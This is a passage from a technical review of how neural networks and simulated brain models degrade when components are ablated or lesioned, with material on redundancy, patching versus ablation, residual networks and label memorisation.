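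If the answer is the sign of the average, the noise is normally distributed and $\mu/\sigma=0.2$, accuracy is 97.7% with 100 components, 92.1% with 50, 84.1% with 25, 65.5% with 4 and 57.9% with 1. This curve has no cliff, and it is probably the closest of the five to what people mean by graceful degradation.

The curve is flatter when the noise is correlated across components. If the correlation between any two components' noise is 0.1, removing three quarters of the hundred lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by only about 10%, because averaging over more components stops helping much long before the hundredth. A very flat curve can therefore mean that most of the copies added little even before any were removed.

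### Telling the mechanisms apart

The table shows what each system predicts for four kinds of removal.

| System | One component removed | Share $f$ removed at random, on average | Most important first | Several removed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One essential unit | Total loss for that unit, none for the others | $1-f$ | Total loss at the first removal | Total loss if the set includes the unit |
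| A hundred contributors with a threshold | No loss of accuracy | Full accuracy through 39, failure at the 40th | Same as random | Any 40 cause failure, and no 39 do |
| Ten stages in series | Total loss for any stage | $(1-f)^{10}$ | Total loss at the first removal | No worse than losing one stage |
| Three full copies | No loss | $1-f^3$ | No loss until the third removal | Total loss only if all three go |
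| Averaging a hundred noisy copies | About 0.5% of the signal-to-noise ratio | $\sqrt{1-f}$ of the signal-to-noise ratio | Same as random | Slightly more than the single losses added up |

Different mechanisms can produce the same averaged curve. The line $1-f$ fits one essential unit, a hundred equal contributors, and a threshold with evenly spread margins. The curve $(1-f)^{10}$ fits both ten bottlenecks in a row and ten fully distributed layers. A plateau followed by a drop fits a threshold and a set of redundant copies, and it also fits a single essential unit if the experimenter happened to remove the idle units first.

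Individual runs, or removals of one component at a time, will reveal an essential unit or stage. They will not distinguish a threshold system from a set of full copies, because the first removal leaves accuracy unchanged in both. The margin does distinguish them, because it shrinks with every removal from the threshold system but stays constant with full copies until the last copy is removed.

Joint removal gives another test. For components $i$ and $j$, compare the damage from removing both with the sum of the separate damages:

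$$I_{ij} = \text{loss}(i,j) - \text{loss}(i) - \text{loss}(j)$$

For equal contributors to a sum, $I$ is zero. For two stages in series it is $1-1-1=-1$, because removing the second stage does no further damage. For a component and its only spare it is $1-0-0=+1$. The calculation should use the output or the margin, since measuring loss in accuracy introduces a threshold that can make even a simple sum look like a set of spares. Testing pairs is not always enough. With three full copies, $I$ is zero for every pair, and only removing all three shows that they matter.

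### Proved bounds on neuron failures

In the threshold system, the margin of 40 tells us in advance how many removals are safe. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, prove a similar guarantee for trained networks. Suppose a network approximates its target to within $\epsilon'$, while the task tolerates an error of $\epsilon$. The difference is the slack. In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of activations between 0 and 1. If $w_m$ is the size of the largest weight, a dead neuron changes the output by at most $w_m$, so the network stays within tolerance as long as

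$$N_{\text{fail}} \le \frac{\epsilon-\epsilon'}{w_m}$$

With a slack of 0.05 and a largest weight of 0.01, any five neurons can fail safely. The bound is tight, so no larger number is safe if an adversary can choose the neurons and the input. Random failures on ordinary inputs would usually do much less damage.

In a multilayer network, a failure disturbs every layer after it. If $K$ is the steepest slope of the activation function, $N$ the number of working neurons in a later layer and $w$ the largest weight entering that layer, the layer multiplies the error by at most $KNw$. The standard sigmoid function has $K=1/4$, so with a hundred neurons per layer, this factor is 1 when the largest weight is 0.04 and 2.5 when it is 0.1. After three layers at 2.5, the worst-case error has grown about sixteenfold, so the bound guarantees tolerance of correspondingly fewer failures.

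The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The activation function has a limited range and a limited slope. The activation functions in most current transformers have no upper limit, so the bound does not carry over to them directly.
- The network is more accurate than the task requires. A network with the fewest neurons that could do the task tolerates no failure at all, since otherwise a smaller one would have sufficed.
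- Nobody retrains the network after the damage.
- A dead neuron sends zero. If a faulty neuron can send a value of any size, a single one can break any network, which is spoofing taken to its extreme.

The theorem also guarantees only the flat part at the start of the curve. Once the slack is used up, a network may degrade gradually or collapse, and the bound is the same in both cases.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider neurons that fail at random rather than neurons chosen by an adversary. They show that calculating the expected error accurately is NP-hard in general. To approximate it, they assume that neurons fail independently with a probability between about 0.0001 and 0.001, that layers have at least about 100 neurons, and that neighbouring neurons compute similar things. The variance of the output error is then a sum over layers, with each layer's term proportional to its failure probability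 divided by its width. One narrow layer can therefore dominate the sum and become a single point of failure. Widening a layer reduces the variance but not the mean error.

In small networks trained to read handwritten digits, the variance did fall in proportion to width. The result is useful for the hardware failures it was designed for, but those failure rates are so low that it describes only about the first 0.1% of a degradation curve.

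### Patching measures a contrast, ablation a level

Researchers often use activation patching alongside ablation and treat both as evidence of how much a component matters. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that the two methods measure different quantities, even in a network that only adds up its components' contributions.

Take two inputs, A and B. The network answers correctly when its score is positive on A and negative on B. Let $c_i(x)$ be component $i$'s contribution to the score on input $x$, and $s(x)$ the total. Then

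$$\text{patching } i \text{ from A into B:}\quad s(B) + c_i(A) - c_i(B)$$
$$\text{ablating } i \text{ on B:}\quad s(B) - c_i(B)$$

Patching changes the score by the difference in the component's contribution between the two inputs, while ablation removes its full contribution on one of them. Either effect can therefore be large when the other is small.

Suppose two components contribute $(2, 2)$ on A and $(-1, -1)$ on B, and nothing else affects the score.

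| Input and intervention | First component | Second component | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, intact | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B, intact | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| B, first component patched from A | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B, first component ablated | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A, first component ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two components are interchangeable, so the second gives the same results. Patching either one from A into B flips the answer, but ablating either one doesn't flip it on either input. An experimenter who only patched would conclude that each component controls the answer, and one who only ablated would conclude that neither matters. The direction of patching also matters, since patching one component from B into A gives $2-1=1$, which leaves A's answer unchanged.

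Khemais calls this redundancy and notes that it looks just like self-repair, though no repair takes place. The example is at least as close to the threshold system above, because each component supplies half of the score and the margin happens to be large enough to absorb the loss of one. An experimenter who recorded the score on B would see it go from −2 to −1 when either component was removed, and would not conclude that the component was idle.

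Patching and ablation can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose one component contributes −3 on both inputs and another contributes 5 on A and 1 on B, so the scores are 2 and −2. Patching the first component changes nothing, because its contribution is the same on both inputs. Ablating it raises the scores to 5 and 1, so the network gives A's answer to both. Ablation makes this component look essential, although it carries no information about which input the network received.

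These results are for zero ablation. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's average over the two inputs, the score on B changes by

$$\tfrac12\big(c_i(A)+c_i(B)\big) - c_i(B) = \tfrac12\big(c_i(A)-c_i(B)\big)$$

which is half of the effect of patching. The constant component would then correctly appear to carry nothing. In the $(2,2)$ and $(-1,-1)$ case the score on B would rise from −2 to −0.5, still without a flip. Some of the disagreement between patching and ablation therefore comes from the choice of zero as the replacement value.

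### When ablation forces both inputs onto one answer

The theory also covers the removal of several components at once, and gives exact conditions under which a network that distinguished A from B stops doing so. Let $q(A)$ and $q(B)$ be the total contributions of the removed set. Khemais proves that both scores land on their original average, $\bar s = \tfrac12\big(s(A)+s(B)\big)$, if and only if two conditions hold:

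1. The removed contributions cancel across the pair, so $q(A)+q(B)=0$.
2. Everything left in the network gives the same score on both inputs.

For example, suppose the removed set contributes 3 on A and −3 on B, and the rest of the network contributes 1 on both. The score is 4 on A and −2 on B before the ablation, and 1 on both afterwards. The network now gives A's answer to both inputs, so it always gets B wrong. These errors are systematic, unlike those of a network that guesses.

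The second condition does most of the work. It alone makes the two scores equal, and the first only fixes their common value at the average. In practice neither will hold exactly, so there is also a version with a tolerance. Write $\bar q$ for the average removed contribution and $\Psi$ for the difference between A and B that survives the removal. The new scores are

$$\bar s - \bar q + \tfrac12\Psi \ \text{ on A} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar s - \bar q - \tfrac12\Psi \ \text{ on B}$$

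If $|\bar s| > |\bar q| + \tfrac12|\Psi|$, both scores have the same sign as $\bar s$, so the network gives both inputs the same answer. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The example with the constant −3 does not meet it, because $\bar s$ is 0, but the ablation still left both scores positive.

All this assumes that contributions add up, that removing some leaves the others unchanged, and that the answer depends on the sign of a linear score. Real transformers violate the second assumption, because later components read what earlier ones wrote. Khemais calculates the resulting error for one attention head and the MLP in the same block. Let $r$ be the vector that the MLP block reads, $g$ the function it computes (including normalisation), and $\eta$ the part of the head's output that the ablation removes. The MLP's output changes by

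$$g(r-\eta)-g(r) = -Dg(r)\,\eta - R, \qquad \|R\|\le \Lambda\|\eta\|^2$$

where $Dg$ is the derivative of $g$ and $\Lambda$ limits how sharply $g$ curves. The error is zero if the experimenter ablates only the MLP. When a head is ablated, the leading term grows in proportion to $\eta$, so removing a head with a large output can invalidate the additive prediction.

### Tests on trained transformers

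Khemais tested these predictions on five small transformers, each with four layers and four heads per layer. The networks read three key–value pairs followed by a marker and a symbol, and had to return the right value. After marker A the symbol was the key itself, and after marker B it was an encoded key that the network had to decode by a fixed rule before looking up the value. Decoding a plain key or failing to decode an encoded one gives a characteristic wrong answer, so the experimenter can tell whether a network is applying one rule to both formats or making unsystematic errors.

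Patching and ablation had clearly different effects in another network trained on the same task. Patching its first-layer MLP flipped the answer in 85% of cases and typically moved the score slightly past the donor input's own score. Ablating the matching directions in that MLP's weights still left the network correct on 57% of the receiving inputs. The correct answer and the predicted wrong answer together made up 99.3% of responses, so the ablation had removed the choice between the rules but left the lookup working.

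The collapse conditions did less well. Across 39 sets of removed components and 120 input pairs for each, the tolerance condition held in only 10% of cases, while the network gave the predicted single answer in 44.5%. The condition is hard to meet because $\bar s$ averages a positive and a negative score, so it is usually small. It was still useful for ranking ablations, because sets that met it more often also collapsed more often.

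One network failed on a different input format under each of two ablations. Ablating one head made it give the characteristic wrong answer to 93% of format-A inputs, while it still answered 96% of format-B inputs correctly. When the ablation also included the MLP in the same block, the network answered 99.7% of format-A inputs correctly and gave the wrong answer to 97.7% of format-B inputs. A degradation curve for format A alone would have dropped almost to zero and then recovered after more damage. The theory predicts the same collapse from both ablations if both meet its conditions, but the larger one met the tolerance condition on only 0.8% of pairs.

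Khemais also looked for a cutoff beyond which the additive model fails, using the largest gap between the score the model predicted after an ablation and the score the damaged network produced. In the first 14 ablations, the model predicted the network's answers accurately when the gap was below 6.78 and inaccurately when it was above 9.95, and no gaps fell between those values. Across all 39 ablations, nine broke this rule and seven had gaps between the two values. Larger gaps still tended to go with less accurate predictions, with a rank correlation of −0.83. On a second task, tested on one smaller network, the correlation was −0.90, although Khemais had to lower the threshold for counting a component as relevant to get enough ablations to compare.

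Evidence from a pretrained language model is more mixed. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) searched Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for the components that decide how it completes a sentence with the right name, and selected six for each of five versions of the task. Zeroing all six reduced the score difference between the paired inputs to 17–40% of its original size in four versions, but only to 76% in the fifth.

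The effects of patching and ablation differed in all five, by between 0.22 and 0.85 of the original score difference. This is weak confirmation, because the theory doesn't predict how large the difference should be, and the search had selected components for their strong effect under patching. In the three versions where the set included both a head and an MLP, Khemais also compared their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. The discrepancy was 7%, 12% and 33% of the separate effects' combined size, so adding up single ablations was a fair approximation for one pair and a poor one for another. The head and the MLP were in different blocks in all three versions, and the theory gives a formula only for when they are in the same block.

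## Lesions in small simulated networks of memory and language

The idea that a distributed system degrades gracefully began in brain research. In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley removed parts of rats' cortex before or after training them to find food in mazes. The amount he removed affected how well the rats learned and remembered the mazes, but the location made no difference. He called the effect of the amount "mass action". He attributed the irrelevance of location to "equipotentiality", the capacity of any intact part of the cortex to carry out the functions of a lost part.

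Mass action alone reveals little about mechanism, because a larger lesion is also more likely to hit a single essential area. Equipotentiality is the stronger claim, since it implies that lesions of the same size do about the same harm wherever they fall. Lashley generalised too far, since small lesions in some areas of the human brain can destroy the ability to speak or understand speech. His results might also have come from a cortex made of specialised areas, because rats can find their way by sight, smell and touch.

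In the 1980s David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton made graceful degradation part of their case for connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple units. They applied the term to faulty inputs as well as to damage: a network might retrieve the right memory although one of the cues was wrong. One of their examples links the sight of a rose, a pattern of +1s and −1s over four input units, to its smell, a pattern over four output units. If $a_j$ is the value of input unit $j$ and $b_i$ the desired value of output unit $i$, the weight between them is

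$$w_{ij} = \tfrac14\, b_i a_j$$

Each output unit then receives four contributions of $b_i/4$. Removing one input unit reduces every output to three quarters of its proper value but does not change its sign, as with the equal contributors above.

The same sixteen weights can also store the association between the sight and smell of a steak, if the second set of weights is added to the first. Suppose the sight of the rose is the pattern $(1,-1,-1,1)$ and the sight of the steak is $(-1,1,-1,1)$. The intact network recalls each smell without interference from the other. Removing the first and third input units leaves the sign of every output correct. Removing the first and second makes the two sights identical, so the network produces the same mixture of smells for both. Although every association is spread over all the weights, the damage from losing two input units depends on which two are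 lost.

### Recovery without practice

Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski reported another effect of distributed representation in 1986. Their network had 30 units for the letters of a word, 30 for features of its meaning and 20 in between, and it learned 20 words. After they damaged the network and retrained it on 18 of the words, its performance on the other two also improved, which was possible because the words shared weights.

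Stone and Jupp, in *Free-Lunch Learning*, prove that such recovery is a necessary consequence of storing associations in distributed form. A linear network shows how it can happen. Let $x$ be the input for an unpractised word and $d$ a random change that damage makes to the weights of one output unit. The error on that word is $d\cdot x$. Retraining on other words, by the smallest change that corrects them, removes the part of $d$ that lies along their inputs. If $x_\perp$ is the part of $x$ that has no overlap with those inputs, the remaining error is $d\cdot x_\perp$. When $d$ is equally likely to point in any direction,

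$$\frac{\text{mean squared error after retraining}}{\text{mean squared error before}} = \frac{\|x_\perp\|^2}{\|x\|^2}$$

The error on an unpractised word therefore falls on average whenever that word shares something with the practised ones. It can still rise in a single case if two parts of the error had cancelled each other and retraining removed only one.

The effect was small in an unreviewed re-run, cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, which replaced the original learning procedure with backpropagation, the usual way of training networks today. The re-run set half the weights to zero, kept them there, and retrained the remaining weights on 18 words. Over 30 networks, average accuracy on the individual meaning features of the other two words rose from 80.5% to 82.5%. The change in individual networks ranged from −10 to +15 points, with a standard deviation of 5.9, so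 the average gain is less than two standard errors from zero. With four times as much retraining, accuracy fell by 5 points because of catastrophic forgetting.

The gain also depended on how cybertronai constructed the meanings, each of which combined two of four shared prototypes with a little noise. When the meanings were random and unrelated, the unpractised words did not recover at all.

### Damage to one kind of knowledge

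Some people with brain damage lose much of their knowledge of living things but keep most of their knowledge of nonliving things. One patient could define 8% of the living things he heard named and 79% of the nonliving things. Other patients show the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. The most straightforward interpretation is that the brain stores the two categories separately.

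Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, produced both deficits in a network without separate stores. The network had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning. Of the meaning units, 60 represented visual properties and 20 represented functional ones, such as what a thing is for. To set these proportions, they had students underline visual and functional descriptions in dictionary definitions. The ratio of visual to functional descriptions was 7.7 to 1 for living things and 1.4 to 1 for nonliving things. A living thing used on average 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and a nonliving thing used 9.4 and 6.7.

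The network learned ten things of each kind. It had to produce the name when given a picture, and the picture when given a name. An answer counted as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other nineteen, so guessing would score 0.05. The table shows the effect of destroying visual units. The "match" rows compare the activity of the meaning units with the correct pattern, scaled so that the intact network scores 1.

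| Visual units destroyed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonliving things, share correct | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Living things, share correct | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Living things, match over all meaning units | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Living things, match over functional units only | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

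Destroying functional units had the opposite effect. At 99% damage, accuracy on nonliving things was 0.73, while living things stayed at 1.00 throughout.

The same damage thus lowered accuracy gradually for one category but steeply for living things, where it fell by 48 points between 60% and 80% damage. But the match over all meaning units declined fairly steadily, so part of the steep drop comes from scoring each answer as right or wrong.

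The last row of the table helps explain why the patients also tend to forget what living things do, though less severely than what they look like. In the network, functional knowledge of living things deteriorated even though the lesion spared every functional unit. Farah and McClelland attribute this to a need for "critical mass". The meaning units are connected to one another, and each needs support from the others to reach its proper activity. Enough support remains after a few losses, but after many the surviving units fail too, so this kind of distribution protects a network from light damage but makes heavy damage worse. A living thing has only about two functional units, which therefore depend heavily on its visual ones.

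Partial damage may do more harm than complete damage. In another experiment they cut connections from the name units to the visual meaning units. Accuracy on named nonliving things fell to 0.66 with 80% of the connections cut, but was 0.80 with nearly all of them cut. They suggest that the surviving connections produced wrong patterns in the visual units, which then interfered with the functional ones. This would be spoofing, in the sense used above, by the network's own damaged parts. The standard errors are 0.07 and 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance, but later work gives a reason to expect it.

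### Concentrated and scattered damage

Brain damage can be focal, as when a stroke destroys a patch of tissue, or diffuse, as when a degenerative disease thins out a wide area. *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models* argues that the usual ways of damaging simulated networks are biologically implausible, and compares the two kinds of damage in a model of the visual system. It proposes that focal damage impairs whatever the damaged area computes, while diffuse damage impairs thinking because the brain as a whole is a distributed device.

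Ruppin and Reggia (1995), in *Patterns of Functional Damage in Neural Network Models of Associative Memory*, analysed focal damage in a memory network whose units have positions in space. They predicted that several separate lesions do more harm than a single lesion of the same total size, and that narrow slits do more harm than round holes. Multi-infarct dementia, a decline caused by many small strokes, motivated the work. In this condition, mental impairment correlates more closely with the amount of poorly functioning tissue than with the amount of dead tissue.

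There is a simple geometric explanation if units near the edge of a lesion work badly because they have lost input from their neighbours. Around a round lesion of radius 10, an impaired rim of width 1 has an area of $\pi(11^2-10^2)=21\pi$. Four lesions of radius 5 destroy the same total area, but their rims total $4\pi(6^2-5^2)=44\pi$, more than twice as much. A slit also has more edge than a circle of the same area.

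### Damage to one half or to both

The front parts of the left and right temporal lobes both support knowledge of what words and objects mean. Patients who have had one of these regions surgically removed usually score within the normal range on standard tests of that knowledge. Semantic dementia damages both regions and severely impairs this knowledge, even though much of each region may remain. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues (2013) asked whether a network would show the same difference when the total damage was equal.

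Their network had a layer for visual features, a layer for verbal descriptions including names, and 64 hidden units in two pools, one for each side of the brain. It had about 90% of the possible connections within each pool, but only 10% of those between the pools. The network learned 48 objects in six categories. The researchers then removed connections into and out of the pools at random, either a share $p$ on both sides or a share $2p$ on one side. They tested whether the network could name a picture. They also tested whether its response to a name was more similar to its response to the right picture than to its responses to seven others in the same category.

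Across ten trained networks, damage to both pools quickly reduced performance on both tests, while even the complete loss of one pool had a fairly small effect. The gap widened as the damage increased, and it persisted whether the damage came in stages or all at once and whether or not the network could relearn. The left pool had slightly more connections to the verbal layer, so losing it harmed naming more than losing the right pool did, but less than the same amount of damage spread over both.

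To find the cause, Schapiro and colleagues built a simpler version in which signals travel only from input to output and the two pools are not connected to each other. Training this network is the same as training one with a single hidden layer, because nothing distinguishes the pools until the lesion. Damage to one pool was still less harmful than damage to both.

1. An object's name and its picture each produce a pattern of input to the hidden units. The network can match them if the patterns point in similar directions, which it measures by the cosine of the angle between them. For simplicity, suppose the cosine is 1 before the damage.
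2. Damage distorts the patterns. If a share $R$ of the connections into one side survives, the cosine on that side falls to about $R$.
3. Damage also weakens the patterns. The length of each falls to about $\sqrt R$ of its original value, so the product of the two lengths falls to $R$.
4. The cosine over both sides is an average of the left and right cosines, weighted by those products. With $R_l$ and $R_r$ surviving on the left and right,

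$$\text{overall cosine} = \frac{R_l\cdot R_l + R_r\cdot R_r}{R_l+R_r}$$

Steps 2 and 3 follow if the weights into a hidden unit are uncorrelated. Name and picture use different connections, and a random lesion keeps a share $R$ of each, so the dot product of the two patterns shrinks to $R^2$ of its original value. Each pattern is a sum of uncorrelated terms, so its length shrinks only to $\sqrt R$ of the original. The cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths, so it shrinks by a factor of $R^2/(\sqrt R\cdot\sqrt R) = R$. In the trained networks the average correlation was about 0.03, and the simulated cosines closely followed the equation.

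The formula gives these values for equal amounts of total damage:

| Connections removed, both sides together | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over both sides | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| All on one side | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

When only one side is damaged, its distorted patterns also become weak, so the intact side dominates. The lowest value comes when the damaged side has lost about 59% of its connections. Damage beyond this point helps, because a weak wrong signal does less harm than a strong one, and no signal does none. This is a plausible mechanism for Farah and McClelland's reversal. When both sides are equally damaged, neither can dominate, and the distortion remains in full.

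The network can still choose the wrong picture when the cosine is 1.00, because its choice also depends on how similar the wrong pictures are and on random noise in its activity. Half the units average out less of this noise than all of them do. In the full network, the connections among hidden units add to the damage because distorted activity passes repeatedly through damaged connections. Since the links between the pools are sparse, most of that distortion stays on the side where it began.

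In Schapiro and colleagues' networks, knowledge was no more redundant between the two sides than within them, unlike in the model of full copies above. They tested this by leaving out whole hidden units when they compared the patterns, either $2x$ from one side or $x$ from each, without disturbing the rest. Whether the units came from one side or both made no reliable difference in any of the networks. They do not rule out redundancy between the sides in real brains.

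The comparison also shows that the importance of a lesion's location depends on whether units or connections are removed. In the one-way network, a missing hidden unit contributes nothing and leaves the others' activity unchanged, so its location doesn't matter. But a hidden unit that has lost half its incoming connections keeps sending a distorted signal. Someone who only deleted units from this network would conclude, like Lashley, that only the amount of damage matters, and would miss the large effect of where connections are cut.

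### Size and the designers' choices

In a network of a few dozen units, a selective deficit may be due to chance. Suppose two tasks use the same units, but each unit happens to matter slightly more for one task than for the other. Removing a random share of the units will then harm one task more, and a different random selection may harm the other more, which looks like a double dissociation. The typical gap between the two deficits shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of units $n$ grows, so it would be ten times smaller in a network a hundred times larger.

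Information is often unevenly spread in small networks, and removing one unit can have large effects peculiar to that network. Schapiro and colleagues therefore used 400 hidden units instead of 64 in their experiments with lesions to whole units. Chance differences shrink with the square root of the number of units, so this change reduces them by a factor of 2.5. One-sided damage still did less harm than two-sided damage. Lesions to connections have less erratic effects because a network has many more connections than units.

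Farah and McClelland's double dissociation comes from how their network represents living and nonliving things, not from this kind of accident. On average, 88% of the units that represent a living thing's meaning are visual, compared with 58% for a nonliving thing. A larger network with the same proportions would have the same imbalance, though the deficit might be milder. Ruppin and Reggia predict that losing the same fraction of units reduces performance much less in larger networks.

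These networks degraded gracefully partly because of how their designers built and trained them. Farah and McClelland decided in advance which visual and functional units would represent each object. They also shrank every weight by 2% after each round of training to spread the associations over more connections, and without this the network was much more easily damaged. Schapiro and colleagues let the hidden units form their own representations, but they too attribute their network's robustness to noise and weight shrinkage during training, and to retraining after damage.

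That doesn't weaken the argument from possibility. A single network with no separate store for living things is enough to show that a double dissociation does not prove separate stores. But it cannot show how the brain stores such knowledge, or how widely a network will spread its computation when its design and training don't favor spreading it.

Even when a network learns its own solution, a smooth decline in performance may be of little help in identifying that solution. Jarne and Laje trained small recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, on tasks that involve timing and control. Performance declined gracefully as they damaged more connections, shrank the networks or lengthened the time intervals. Yet different networks had learned to solve the same task with different internal dynamics.

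## Comparisons of networks that differ in one design or training choice

To find out which property of a network shapes its degradation curve, an experimenter can train two networks that differ in one respect and damage both in the same way. Because the replacement value, unit, removal order and measure are the same for both, a difference between the curves most likely comes from the design or training choice. Ablating a single network cannot establish such a cause. The comparison does not show how the choice changes the curve, and few experimenters have managed to vary only one property between the networks.

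### Skip connections

In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

The skip connection is the direct route for $y_{i-1}$, and a transformer's residual stream works the same way. VGG, an older design for image recognition, has no skip connections, so each layer receives only the previous layer's output.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared a 15-layer VGG with a 110-layer residual network made of 54 blocks, both trained to classify CIFAR-10's small photographs into ten classes. Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting one block of the residual network usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few blocks that downsample (lower the image's resolution), where deleting one had a modest effect. A 200-layer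 residual network trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset behaved similarly.

Deletion differs somewhat between the two designs. In the residual network it sets $f_i$ to zero, and the next block still receives most of its usual input. In VGG, the layer after the gap receives the output of a layer that never fed directly into it during training. That output may still contain the information about the image in a form that the next layer can't use, so the collapse does not prove that every VGG layer supplies something irreplaceable.

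The networks also differ in depth, so deleting one layer removes a fifteenth of VGG, while deleting one block removes a fifty-fourth of the residual network. That can't explain the whole contrast, because deleting ten random blocks, 19% of the total, left the residual network with an error of about 20%, where chance would be 90%. Veit and colleagues describe the loss up to that point as slight, although the error had risen from 6.1% in the intact network. The error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks and was severe at twenty. It also rose smoothly as they swapped more pairs of blocks, which put late processing before early processing.

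### Many paths or one running estimate

To explain this robustness, Veit and colleagues expand the equation. With two blocks,

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

so a signal can pass through both blocks, either one, or neither. That makes four paths, and $n$ blocks make $2^n$. Deleting a layer of VGG breaks its only path, while deleting a residual block closes half of the paths and leaves the rest open. On this view the paths behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are averaged, and performance declines smoothly as members drop out. Ten deletions leave $2^{44}$ of $2^{54}$ paths, or about one in a thousand. (The paper gives one in a million, apparently a slip.)

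Short paths matter most during training. In the 54-block network, almost all of the signal that adjusts the weights came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. Veit and colleagues then trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, which centred the path lengths on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for ordinary training, so the long paths seem unnecessary for training. They add that deletion mostly removes long paths, because the share of paths of length $x$ that survive $d$ deletions is

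$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}$$

After ten deletions, 34% of the paths of length 5 remain, but only 8% of those of length 11 and 1.5% of those of length 17. Even among the paths regarded as effective, most are gone.

The fraction of paths deleted is a poor guide to damage, even when the expansion into paths is exact. If each block adds 5% of its input, 54 blocks multiply the input by $1.05^{54}\approx 13.9$. Expanding this product gives $2^{54}$ terms, one per path. Deleting a block removes half of the terms but lowers the output by only 4.8%, because a path through $k$ blocks carries $0.05^k$ of the input. In a real network the expansion isn't exact, because $f_2$ is non-linear and can't be applied to each term of a sum separately.

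A rival explanation is that the skip connections carry a shared estimate of the answer, which each block refines a little. Deleting a block then removes one small correction, and swapping two blocks does little harm as long as neither depends much on the other's correction. The 5% example fits both explanations equally well, though they make different predictions in some cases.

Every block lies on exactly half of the paths, so counting paths predicts that all blocks matter equally. The downsampling blocks are an exception, which refinement explains, because they change the format of the estimate instead of correcting it. In *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025) skipped 37 of the 54 blocks in a network of the same depth, and the best and worst choices of blocks differed by 49.61 points of accuracy. Every choice leaves $2^{17}$ paths,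 so counting paths predicts no difference between them.

The refinement account also has trouble with transformers. If the residual stream holds a usable estimate throughout, reading out the answer one layer early should do little harm. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) reports that this significantly worsened the loss of small language models trained in the ordinary way. Their loss also jumped as soon as the researchers skipped layers in the middle. Loss is more sensitive to small changes than accuracy, which may account for part of the contrast with the image networks. Still, these transformers did not degrade gracefully, even though they had skip connections. Skip connections make it possible for layers to share an estimate, but whether a network learns to use them that way depends on training.

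### True and shuffled labels

Networks of identical design can also differ in robustness because of their training data. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on correctly labelled images and others on images with partly or wholly shuffled labels. They then zeroed each network's units in ten different random orders. In convolutional networks, they treated a whole filter, which detects the same pattern everywhere in the image, as one unit. Because a network can learn shuffled labels only by memorising the images, they measured accuracy on the training images rather than on new ones.

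Accuracy started near 100% and ended at chance, but it fell significantly sooner in the networks trained on shuffled labels. This held for a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, though more shuffling did not always mean a steeper fall. Adding random noise to all units, tested only on the first two, also hurt networks trained on shuffled labels more than those trained on correct labels.

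Morcos and colleagues call the steeper fall a greater "reliance on single directions". Their explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to carry something the network needs. If recognising an image requires several particular units, they behave like the stages in series above. With a tenth of all units removed at random, the network still has an 81% chance of recognising an image that needs two units, but only a 12% chance with one that needs twenty. This agrees with Zhao and Zhang's finding, described above, that memorising networks need more units per class. A steep curve would then indicate a computation spread over many units, although it is usually taken to indicate one concentrated in a few. Alternatively, networks may classify memorised images by narrower margins. Accuracy curves alone can't separate these explanations.

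The link to generalisation also appeared without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. A plot of robustness against generalisation error for all 200 networks showed two clusters, with some correlation within them too. The networks differed in their starting weights, the order of the training images, and their learning rate, which the researchers varied to get a spread of results. The learning rate may have influenced both generalisation and robustness, so this is a correlation and not a controlled comparison.

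The area under the ablation curve correlates strongly with accuracy on new images, at least in small networks. Across another 192 networks with 96 combinations of training settings, the rank correlation was 0.914. When Morcos and colleagues drew random subsets of 48 settings and picked the setting with the largest area, they got the best setting only 13% of the time but one of the best five 83% of the time. In a network trained to classify digits, the area began to shrink when the training and test losses began to diverge. An experimenter could therefore use the ablation curve as a warning of overfitting without setting aside test data.

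Batch normalisation gives a cleaner comparison. It rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread over every batch of inputs. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust than networks trained without it. Their units were also less selective, by the index

$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

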